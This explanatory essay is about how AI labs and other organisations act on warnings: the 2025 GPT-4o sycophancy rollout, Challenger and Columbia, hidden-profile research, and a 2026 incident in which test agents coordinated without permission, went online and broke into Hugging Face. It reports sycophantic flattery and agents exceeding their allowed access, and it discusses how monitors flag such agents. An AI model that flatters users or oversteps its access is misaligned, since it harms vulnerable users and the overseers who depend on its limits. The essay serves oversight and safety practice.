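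Outsiders' reports have had mixed results. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a security flaw that let an eavesdropper infer the topic of an encrypted chat. The researchers notified 28 providers of language models in June 2025 and supplied technical details, with a working demonstration on request. By November, they could name four companies with fixes: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some of the others declined, and several never responded despite repeated attempts. A complaint about a model's judgement may well fare worse, because it is harder to demonstrate than a security flaw.

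### Following a finding to its end

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that organisations track the problems they find, rank them by risk, fix them, and check that the fixes haven't caused new problems. It calls red-teaming without these steps "performative". Feffer and colleagues suggest asking who is in charge of each remedy, how the organisation will evaluate it, and what holds people accountable. The following procedure covers both sets of advice for a fault in a model's behaviour.

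1. Name an owner. This should be one person, with enough authority to ask for a change in training, who keeps the original conversation and a note of the product.
2. Write a test that fails. The owner runs it on the current model and records how often the fault appears. If the model passes, the test has probably missed the point, and the owner should go back to the person who reported it.
3. Add similar cases in which the model's behaviour should stay the same, and keep some examples of both kinds out of training.
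4. Choose where to make the change. If the first remedy is a line in the system prompt, set a date for replacing it.
5. Confirm that the change is in the training run, by checking the actual list of datasets and reward settings.
6. Retest on the release candidate, the exact version that the lab intends to release, with the system prompt and filters that users will have. If anyone changes the candidate afterwards, run the test again.
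7. Answer the person who reported the fault. Show them some new answers, or explain why the lab decided against a change.
8. Keep the test and run it on later models.

A large lab can't do all this for every complaint. It can group complaints that seem to have the same cause and reserve the full procedure for serious ones. For the rest, it can legitimately decide to do nothing, as long as it records the decision with a reason and someone can reopen it.

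Sending the reporter some of the model's new answers helps check the correction. An expert who reads ten of them may see at once that the model has learned the wrong lesson. An automated grader using the same mistaken criterion would miss this. People who never hear back will probably also stop reporting.

A tracking system alone doesn't guarantee any of this. On 13 June 2016, a Boeing test pilot found that the redesigned MCAS software was counteracting attempts to trim the plane, which means adjusting it to hold steady without constant force on the controls. One of the test pilots entered the problem into Boeing's tracking system, which kept such reports open until someone resolved them. An engineer who discussed it by email did not think it was a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and gradually end up badly out of trim.

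Nine days after the flight, participants in a review meeting agreed on an "easy fix" and found no real violation of a requirement. They also considered whether a faulty sensor could set MCAS off, and decided that this needed no redesign. According to minutes obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they ordered no additional flight testing because the changes were minimal. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage the problem with well-understood techniques. Competent people had received the warning, discussed it and recorded their decision, but they closed the issue without a flight test to check their reasoning.

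## Weighing expert warnings when deciding to release a model

In April 2025, people who tried out a new version of ChatGPT told colleagues before the launch that its manner felt slightly wrong. Their concern was vaguer than the problem Boeing's engineers knew about when they closed the report on MCAS. OpenAI released the model anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

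GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. For the April update, engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and A/B tested those on some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

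OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's policy researchers had worried about emotional dependence since 2020, and others were studying emotional reliance, but none of this had led to a test that a new model had to pass.

The remaining check was the hands-on "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. OpenAI chose to rely on its good evaluations and A/B results rather than some testers' impressions.

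The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

#### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI's post-mortem and the reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries match on the main events but differ on how clearly anyone had named the problem.

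| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What testers objected to | Tone and style; the model felt "slightly off" | Over-the-top validation, and eagerness to keep the conversation going |
| Whether they called it sycophancy | Not explicitly, in the hands-on testing | Yes; Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss it |
| Why OpenAI released HH | The users who tried it responded well | Performance metrics won out over the vibe check |
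| What OpenAI restored | A version with "more balanced responses" | GG, the March version, which was also sycophantic |

Both accounts of the warning could be true. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the people in the Slack channel may never have used the word in a formal test record. The three employees who described the channel may also remember their warning as clearer than it was, and OpenAI had some reason to remember it as vague.

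The difference matters because a colleague can't easily test "it feels off". If a team reports that a model flatters people, someone can check within a day or two, for example by asking the old and new versions to judge the same hundred bad business plans. If the Slack channel existed before the launch, OpenAI already had that hypothesis and didn't test it.

The A/B test couldn't settle the matter, because people often like flattery. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT, and HH did well on it, possibly in part because it flattered users.

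Restoring GG also left some of the sycophancy in place. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of what happened that spring and summer.

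### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to let more users test models before release. In its longer post-mortem, OpenAI committed more specifically to treating behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy evaluations, sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

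OpenAI has published most about the evaluations. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how, that summer, staff scored answers for sycophancy using conversations that resembled real traffic, and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

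Training against a score has its own risk. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that making crude flattery subtler was a large short-term improvement, but warns that a model could learn to flatter people without their noticing. The same grader might then miss it. Testers who talk to the model for hours would have a better chance of catching it, so the new evaluation doesn't make their impressions redundant.

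OpenAI kept adding tests for related faults. In October 2025, it published new evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* shows that it was still measuring mental health in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of emotional reliance for users under 18 and describes alignment evaluations that could block the model from wider use inside the company. OpenAI introduced the alignment evaluations after one of its research models broke into another company's systems, so their purpose seems to be preventing dangerous actions. They show that OpenAI is willing to hold back a model because of how it behaves in tests, though not necessarily for being too flattering.

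The alpha trial is harder to trace. Astra went to a limited number of organisations before ordinary subscribers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Releasing a model in stages gives a company time to react, but organisations testing an AI for work probably won't reveal how it treats lonely people.

The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer new model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Whoever weighed the next vague objection to a release would have had a similar target to meet, though none of this proves that OpenAI weakened its tests.

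Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a tester's unease has delayed a launch since then, because a company has little reason to announce a model it held back. OpenAI could publish how many objections testers raised before each release and how many led to a delay.

### The Challenger launch

The engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle Challenger had a more specific objection than OpenAI's testers, and NASA had a much more formal process for considering it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of its booster rockets, and one of the joints had failed in the cold.

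Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, had advised against launching. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed the argument from testimony in its 1986 report. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings, the boosters' rubber seals, were at 53°F (12°C), and that launch had the worst leakage past a seal. Rubber hardens in the cold, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

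On a conference call that evening, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Another participant pointed out that seals had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold day had been much worse. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

George Hardy, a manager at NASA, said he was "appalled" by this, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch again. Then a senior manager asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management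 hat, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch.

#### Having to prove that it was unsafe

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he felt he had to prove that they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission. He didn't notice the change until days later.

Nobody could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that if Boisjoly had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them held. A warning about risk can be correct even if the failure it describes usually doesn't happen.

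OpenAI's testers had only impressions to offer against positive metrics, and the company similarly asked whether those impressions were enough to stop the launch. It could instead have asked whether the metrics were enough to justify launching, given that none of them measured what the testers seemed to be noticing.

#### The managers who never heard

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to pass Thiokol's objection further up NASA's launch chain. Late that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the next manager in the chain, about the ships that were to collect the used boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich told the commission that he hadn't known Thiokol had objected, and so did the launch director and the head of NASA's space flight office.

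Mulloy argued that the question belonged at his level and had been resolved there. No existing launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so he saw nothing to report. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. The commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed managers would have gone ahead, which supports his claim even though he made it in hindsight.

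Reinartz asked everyone on the call whether they disagreed with Thiokol's final recommendation. Nobody spoke, but silence at that point was poor evidence of agreement. Boisjoly still disagreed, but his own managers had just decided without polling the engineers, and he felt he had done all he could.

In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the testers' unease apparently reached the people who made the decision, and OpenAI could withdraw its model. A lab can reasonably accept more risk with a release it can reverse, if it will notice faults quickly and has a sound version to return to. OpenAI noticed within days, but the version it returned to had a milder form of the same fault.

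### How a warning becomes routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996, after about ten years of research. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejected the popular story that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that she found that actions which looked like violations had followed NASA's rules. She offered two other explanations.

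Vaughan's first concept, "structural secrecy", describes how an organisation's ordinary divisions keep information from people who need it, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Specialists work separately, and each level of management passes a shorter summary to the next. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) summarises this as the dispersal of knowledge into silos. A formal restriction on NASA launches had applied since July 1985 because of damage to a booster seal. Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior managers knew about neither the restriction nor the waivers. The boosters team didn't classify seal erosion as an anomaly, so the system for reporting anomalies to Aldrich never included it.

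Her better-known concept is the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept a departure from what they once considered safe. Engineers saw damage to the O-rings and tried to fix it, for example with heat-resistant putty. As the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to view the damage as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and each return seemed to confirm that judgement.

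The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described much the same history, in which managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it. It differed from Vaughan mainly about the night before the launch, finding that Thiokol had changed its advice to accommodate a major customer. Lund and another manager remembered a calm discussion of engineering, while Boisjoly remembered pressure. These accounts are compatible if the managers no longer recognised the pressure as unusual. Replacing the managers may help if they were reckless, but new managers who inherit the same habits and summaries will probably make the same decision.

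An AI lab can normalise a fault by comparing each model only with the one before. If a lab accepts any update that is up to 10 per cent more flattering than the previous version, five updates, the number of major ones OpenAI made to GPT-4o in about a year, could make the model 61 per cent more flattering than the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), even though every comparison looked acceptable. A fixed limit, or a comparison with a much older version, would reveal the drift.

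### Why meetings neglect what one person knows

Groups are often bad at using facts that only one member has, even when everyone is willing to share. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Other people had already rated the 16 pieces of information about each candidate as good, neutral or bad, and Candidate A had the most good ones.

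In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, the researchers divided it so that the group together had all of it but each member saw a misleading selection. This is called a hidden profile. The table shows one of the two ways they divided the information.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete profile | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad |

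Each member knew a different two of A's good points, so the group only had to combine them. Members were told that others might have different information. Of the 18 groups whose members all had the complete profiles, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups in which the information was divided.

Discussion didn't help. When information was divided as shown in the table, support for B rose from 61 per cent of members before the meeting to 75 per cent afterwards. Seven groups with divided information chose A, and each happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

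Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone knew everything. Larger groups typically talked for longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on facts everyone had.

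*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) distinguishes two habits that affect which facts come up in a group discussion. People more often mention facts that everyone already knows, and they tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In a release meeting, everyone has probably seen the A/B results, but perhaps only one person has read the conversation in which the model helped someone hide an eating disorder.

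Getting the expert to speak may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about a hiring decision, then a written record of a discussion that included all the information. Even then, hardly anyone found the best answer. Once people have a favourite, they seem to judge new facts by whether those facts support it. So a product manager who has spent a week looking forward to a launch may listen to a tester's whole objection and still find it unconvincing.

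These experiments used invented decisions with little at stake, and in most release meetings no researcher has arranged the facts to mislead people. The experiments also fit OpenAI's case imperfectly, because the decision-makers knew that some testers were uneasy, though they may not have known what the testers had seen.

In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts all three members already knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts known to just one member. The chair of a release meeting could therefore ask the testers to speak first and present their transcripts before anyone shows a graph.

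The question the chair asks may also matter. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* used a murder mystery to test whether groups overlook less when they believe the evidence is sufficient to find a correct answer. "What is causing the testers' unease?" is closer to a question that evidence can settle than "Are we comfortable launching?" is.

A lab could also assign someone to argue against the launch. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the information spread among the group's members is harder to piece together.

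AI might help too. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), language models that assisted members individually roughly halved how often groups repeated facts everyone already knew. A model that addressed the whole group got members to share more of what only they knew. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's results suggest that the extra facts may not change the decision.

### How much a hunch is worth

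A release manager could fairly object that experts have doubts about almost every model. If the lab stopped each time someone felt uneasy, it would release very little, and users would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes. Whether this justifies ignoring a particular warning depends on how often the experts are right.

Suppose 5 per cent of candidate models have a serious fault that the evaluations have missed. Experts flag 60 per cent of the faulty models and also, mistakenly, 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would look like this:

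| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Most flags are false alarms, as the manager suspected. But 30 of the 125 flagged models are faulty, so a flag raises the probability of a serious fault from 5 per cent to 24 per cent. Without a flag, it falls to about 2 per cent.

If 90 per cent of both faulty and sound models would do well in an A/B test, a good result should not change the probability that the flagged model is faulty. About 27 of the 30 faulty models and 85 or 86 of the 95 sound ones would pass, so the probability would still be 24 per cent. For a fault that pleases people, a good result might even be a bad sign. If 95 per cent of flattering models passed but only 80 per cent of sound ones did, passing would raise the probability to about 27 per cent. OpenAI treated its A/B results as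 evidence against the testers' concern, but they were very weak evidence about this particular fault.

Whether to hold the release then depends on how the harm the fault would cause compares with the loss from a delay. If a delay would let the lab find and fix the fault, holding the release is worthwhile when the harm is more than about four times the loss (1 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 4.2). If the lab would find the fault only half the time, the harm must be more than about eight times the loss. For a model nobody had flagged, it must be about 44 times the loss.

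This calculation includes only the harm that would occur before the lab noticed the fault and withdrew the model, so a lab with good monitoring can release more freely. But for a product with 500 million weekly users, a few days of bad advice could easily do more harm than delaying a better personality by a week.

The answer depends heavily on how often experts raise false alarms. If they flagged 40 per cent of sound models instead of 10, a flag would raise the probability of a serious fault only to about 7 per cent, and the manager would have a much better case for releasing the model. A lab can estimate the false alarm rate by recording every flag and whether it proved correct. Serious faults are rare, so this would take years. It would be quicker to mix old versions with known faults into the testers' normal work, without labelling them, and see which ones they flag.

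Agreement between experts is valuable if they reached their views separately. A second independent flag would raise the probability from 24 to about 65 per cent. If the second tester had already read the first one's complaint on Slack, the second flag would add much less. Testers should therefore write down their impressions before discussing them.

### Three rules for releasing a flagged model

OpenAI has promised to let qualitative evidence block a launch, but the promise doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or who decides. The three rules below differ on both points, and a lab can combine them.

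| Rule | Cost when the model is sound | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An expert can veto the release | A delay for each false alarm | Managers press the expert to withdraw the objection |
| The decision-maker must answer each objection in writing | A few hours of senior staff's time | The answers become a formality |
| Volunteers try the model first | A week or more | The volunteers don't resemble the people at risk |

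#### Veto

With the invented figures above, giving the experts a joint veto would delay 95 sound models for every 30 faulty ones it stopped. Giving each expert a separate veto would block even more sound models, for the same reason as in a rubric. With five independent experts, false alarms would block about 41 per cent of them. Experts would probably hesitate to use a veto that stopped launches so often, and the lab would lose the information in their milder doubts.

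A veto also has to belong to someone who is free to use it. Hardy's refusal to launch over Thiokol's objection gave the company something close to a veto. The argument on the call then turned to whether Thiokol would keep objecting. That decision belonged to managers whose firm depended on NASA's business, not to Boisjoly, who would have kept objecting.

#### Written reply

A written reply leaves the decision with the person responsible for the release but makes it harder to dismiss an objection carelessly. The record should contain the objection in words the expert accepts, the reply, and the evidence behind it. At NASA, Hardy did ask Thiokol to put its recommendation in writing. The resulting fax, signed by a Thiokol manager, recommended the launch. When the director of the Marshall centre asked about the matter at five the next morning, Mulloy and Reinartz told him it was resolved, and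 he was shown the fax. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known how strongly the engineers opposed the launch.

For HH, the reply might have been, "Users in the A/B test preferred this version." Anyone who compared that with an objection about flattery could have seen that it left the objection unanswered. A good reply has to cite evidence that would have been different if the expert were right. If no such evidence exists, somebody should run a test to get it before the launch.

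#### Trial release to volunteers

A trial is useful only if it can detect what the expert is worried about. OpenAI had already tried HH on a small number of users, who liked it, so giving it to more people and counting thumbs-up again would have achieved little. OpenAI's proposed alpha trial would ask interested users for direct feedback. Suppose volunteers' written comments reveal a problem in 80 per cent of faulty models and wrongly suggest one in 20 per cent of sound models. Either result would then make the decision about a flagged model much easier, because finding no problem would lower the probability of a serious fault from 24 to about 7 per cent, and finding one would raise it to about 56 per cent.

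The trial also has to last long enough, because dependence could take weeks to develop and flattery may stop being pleasant by the fiftieth reply. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The volunteers are likely to be confident enthusiasts, so clinicians may need to examine the conversations for faults that would matter to someone who is less well. A harmful model would harm the volunteers first, so they should know what the experts are worried about.

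#### When the old model has the same fault

Suppose the clinician's objection to the calorie answer reaches the release meeting for a new model that gives the same answer as the current one but is better in every other respect. A veto would protect nobody from that answer, and it would delay the improvements for everyone until the fix was ready. Requiring a written reply is probably the best rule here. The person responsible could write that the new model is no worse on this point, attach the test that shows it, and name the training run that will include the correction. If that run did not include it, the clinician could bring the reply to the next release meeting, where being no worse than the current model would be a weaker excuse.

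## Raising an alarm while a model is being trained or tested

Training and testing runs go on day and night, without the set time for objections that a release meeting provides, and anyone who sees a problem has to persuade a colleague to interrupt the run. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff came across warning signs three times before the company stopped a set of tests that had gone badly wrong.

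### Fifty-four days at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing communicated with one another and used the internet without permission, and some eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report that OpenAI published on the same day, 26 August. Together they give this sequence:

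| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test and found the communication | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders to an outage found a serious security breach, but their leaders were unaware of the communication's significance | Repaired the affected service and let the tests restart on 7 July |
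| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert pointed to the tests | Began a full investigation and started stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI's evidence matched Hugging Face's | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The alert that led to the full response came about 54 days after the first observation. The team had seen part of the problem in May, more than six weeks before the break-in at another company between 11 and 13 July.

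The advice of 27 June is easier to understand given the test's purpose, which was to measure whether models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, so a security alert may not have seemed surprising. But the on-call staff had also found the unauthorised communication, and eight days later the leaders handling the outage did not understand that this communication was happening or why it mattered.

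Those leaders treated the outage as a security problem. Their staff removed exposed credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service. But some of the models had been in training while the communication was going on, and repairing the service would not change anything they had learned. Someone who knew this might have asked to examine the models before restarting the tests.

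### Why one team could not recognise the problem

OpenAI concluded that AI agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising such behaviour can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training to work together.

Each group would probably ask a different question about the same event. A security engineer would ask whether the weakness was still open, and safety staff would ask who could get hurt. An alignment researcher would ask why models that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, and someone in post-training would check whether the reward signal had encouraged it. In early July, the security engineers had a reassuring answer to their question because they had closed the weakness they knew about. OpenAI reviewed its training records only after the incident, and found that the communication between models had become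 more common during a run that contributed to the main model involved.

As at Hixon level crossing, different groups knew different parts of the problem. OpenAI's specialists had the advantage of all working for one company, but somebody still had to realise that a security alert was worth showing to a person who trained models.

### What the published account leaves out

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI doesn't say which team noticed the problem in May, whether that team told anyone, or what the on-call staff considered in June.

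Mowshowitz says that teams decided not to halt the work and not to pass the information to management. OpenAI's account supports the first claim for June, but for May it shows only that a team saw something. If that team thought the behaviour was harmless, the lab would need clearer rules about what to report. If the team reported it to a queue that nobody read, the lab would need a named person to read reports. If the team told a manager who chose to carry on, the lab would need limits on who can overrule a warning.

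Outside investigators haven't filled the gap. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that their review covered only 7 to 13 July. The warnings came before that period. More information may emerge from the courts or state governments. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

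A company has a decent reason not to publish what employees were thinking, because people who expect public blame may stop reporting problems. But it can describe their reasoning without naming them, as NASA does with pilots' reports. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, so it may publish a fuller account later.

OpenAI's two documents also differ in whether they admit fault. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have". But as with the concerns its policy staff raised in 2020, OpenAI hasn't published how many similar sightings turned out to be harmless.

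### Columbia and the missing photographs

NASA's engineers had the opposite problem in January 2003. They knew what they wanted and asked for it three times, but the person who refused the requests didn't know who had made them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to a piece of insulating foam that hit its left wing about 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the wing's heat protection. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

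Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after Columbia's launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes what happened to their requests.

| Who asked | Whom they asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, chair of the group studying the launch film, on 17 January | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale called a Defense Department representative on 22 January |
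| Bob White, a manager at a NASA contractor, on 21 January | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin called another Defense Department office, saying he was only gathering information |
| Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage, on 21 January | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Shack told him the next day that the shuttle's managers weren't asking for outside images |

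None of these requests started on the official route, which ran through the mission's managers to the flight dynamics officer in Mission Control. Rocha's team sent its request through the engineering directorate, largely because the mission's managers hadn't been taking part in the team's work. As a result, those managers saw the request as something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

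On the morning of 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard that someone had asked the military for pictures. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for them, and none did. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the team assessing the damage, and she later said she hadn't known that its members wanted pictures.

Ham worried that turning the shuttle for a photograph would interrupt the science experiments. According to notes the board obtained, she also said nothing could be done about any damage. Other managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

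#### Having to prove the need for evidence

Rocha's team took the cancellation as a final answer to its own request, although the cancellation was partly a reaction to Hale's call on behalf of the film group. A contractor's manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before NASA would seek the images they needed to assess it.

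Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed a colleague a printout but didn't send the e-mail, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. The next day a Mission Control staff member offered to try to get the images through her own department. He declined because he thought the managers would refuse again.

Rocha's team concluded that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, and Rocha himself accepted the last part of that analysis on 26 January, so managers did not simply ignore engineers who knew the wing had a hole in it. The team had used a computer model on a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. The model predicted serious damage, and the engineers found reasons to discount the prediction. Ham's team never got a full sense of how unsure the engineers were. The engineers' briefing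 on 24 January was so crowded that people stood in the hallway. An hour later, a manager summarised it aloud for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

A request for more information may be easier to refuse than a warning, because the person refusing doesn't feel that they are accepting a danger. NASA's safety staff could have pressed for the information but stayed silent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that their silence undermined the oversight they were supposed to provide, and it recommended an independent technical authority.

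Photographs might not have saved the crew, but Ham could have learned what the engineers wanted by phoning one of them. A lab can therefore adopt a modest rule that whoever turns down a request to stop or investigate must speak to the person who noticed the problem and tell them which request they are answering.

### OpenAI's new rules for escalation

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. Much of the procedure was unfinished when the company described it in August.

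| Change | What it covers | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Which behaviours staff must escalate, and the response for each level | In development |
| Named teams | Which security, safety and other staff must join a response | Planned |
| Decision rights | Who can pause or end work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Planned |
| 30-minute rule | Responders to the most severe alerts pause the activity unless they can establish that the alert is false | In use |
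| Automatic shutdown | Ends a test if nobody answers the alert | In development |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof by making uncertainty a reason to pause. Rocha's team, by contrast, had to show that it needed photographs, and Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that Challenger's boosters would fail.

The rule might still have failed on 27 June, because the on-call staff found out what had caused the alert, and people often treat an explained alert as a false one. OpenAI would need to define a false positive as an alert about behaviour that didn't happen or didn't matter, so that staff couldn't dismiss an alert by saying "it's only the cybersecurity test". The rule also covers only the most severe alerts, so its effect depends heavily on what triggers them. OpenAI's examples of triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between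 agents, which would have covered both the May and June observations.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, in which other AI models read an agent's reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, and detecting a new kind will be harder. People at OpenAI had also noticed the problem weeks before this alert would have come, so detection was only part of what went wrong. OpenAI says the new procedure will cover reports from employees as well as automated alerts.

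The right to stop work is also of limited use to someone who can't find everything that is running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the main model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every test of a given type at once, which would help.

### How false alarms change what people do

If a lab raises too many alarms, its staff will learn to ignore them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab runs 10,000 training and test sessions a day and that one of them has a serious problem. Each alarm takes 30 minutes to check, and the staff on duty have a combined eight hours a day for this, so they can check 16. The lab can choose between two monitors.

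| | Sensitive monitor | Selective monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems it flags | 95% | 70% |
| Harmless sessions it wrongly flags | 1% | 0.1% |
| Alerts per day | About 101 | About 11 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Alerts that staff can check | 16 | All |
| Serious problems that somebody checks | 15% | 70% |

The sensitive monitor flags more of the real problems, but staff using it would check far fewer of them, about 15%, because they can look at only about one alert in six (0.95 × 16 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.15). This assumes that they pick alerts at random and stay equally careful all day, though in practice they would probably become less careful. Someone who dismissed every alert from the sensitive monitor unread would be right 99 times out of 100, and could easily mistake that for good judgement.

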